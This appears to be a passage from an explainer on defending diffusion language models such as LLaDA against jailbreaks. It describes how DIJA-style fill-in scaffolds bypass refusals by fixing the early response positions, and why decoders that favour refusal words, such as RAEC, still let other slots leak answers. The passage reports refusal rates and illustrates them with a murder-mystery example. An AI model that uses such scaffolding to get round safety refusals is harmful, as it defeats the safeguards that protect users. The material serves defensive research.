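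Matching by position may be part of the problem. Suppose the collection contains "The doctor killed the colonel" and the scaffold is "The murderer is the □". The slot is the fifth word, so the method would steer the model away from "colonel", the fifth word of the stored text, and not from "doctor", the correct answer.

Strangely, it also cut LLaDA's refusal rate on plain requests from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the rate of harmful compliance, as scored by the automatic judge, stayed at about 4%. Yusuf and colleagues caution that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell whether users received harmless answers, evasions or damaged text.

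### Why favouring refusals is not enough

A decoder can only choose among the words that the denoiser considers possible. Suppose a blank response gives refusal words a probability of 30% at the first position. A decoder that multiplies their odds by 100 raises this to about 98%. In "The murderer is the □", refusal words might have a probability of 0.01%, and the same boost raises it to only 1%. (The numbers are invented.)

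RAEC may not be able to use the positions that matter most. Wang and colleagues found that refusal words are concentrated in the first 2% to 8% of a response, or roughly the first ten tokens out of 128. If a scaffold fixes those tokens, RAEC has nothing to commit there. Yusuf and colleagues reported that, with no added defence, LLaDA refused 87.4% of plain requests but only 0.7% of those with a DIJA scaffold.

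Forcing a refusal word into one slot does not stop the model from filling in the others. For example, "The murderer is the sorry. The motive was blackmail, and the weapon was the syringe" still reveals two of the three secrets. If a decoder blocked each slot 80% of the time, independently, it would block all three only 51% of the time.

Audit and repair avoids part of this difficulty because it removes text without needing a refusal to replace it. A decoder could also favour A2D's end token, but only after the denoiser has been trained to predict that token in the slots.
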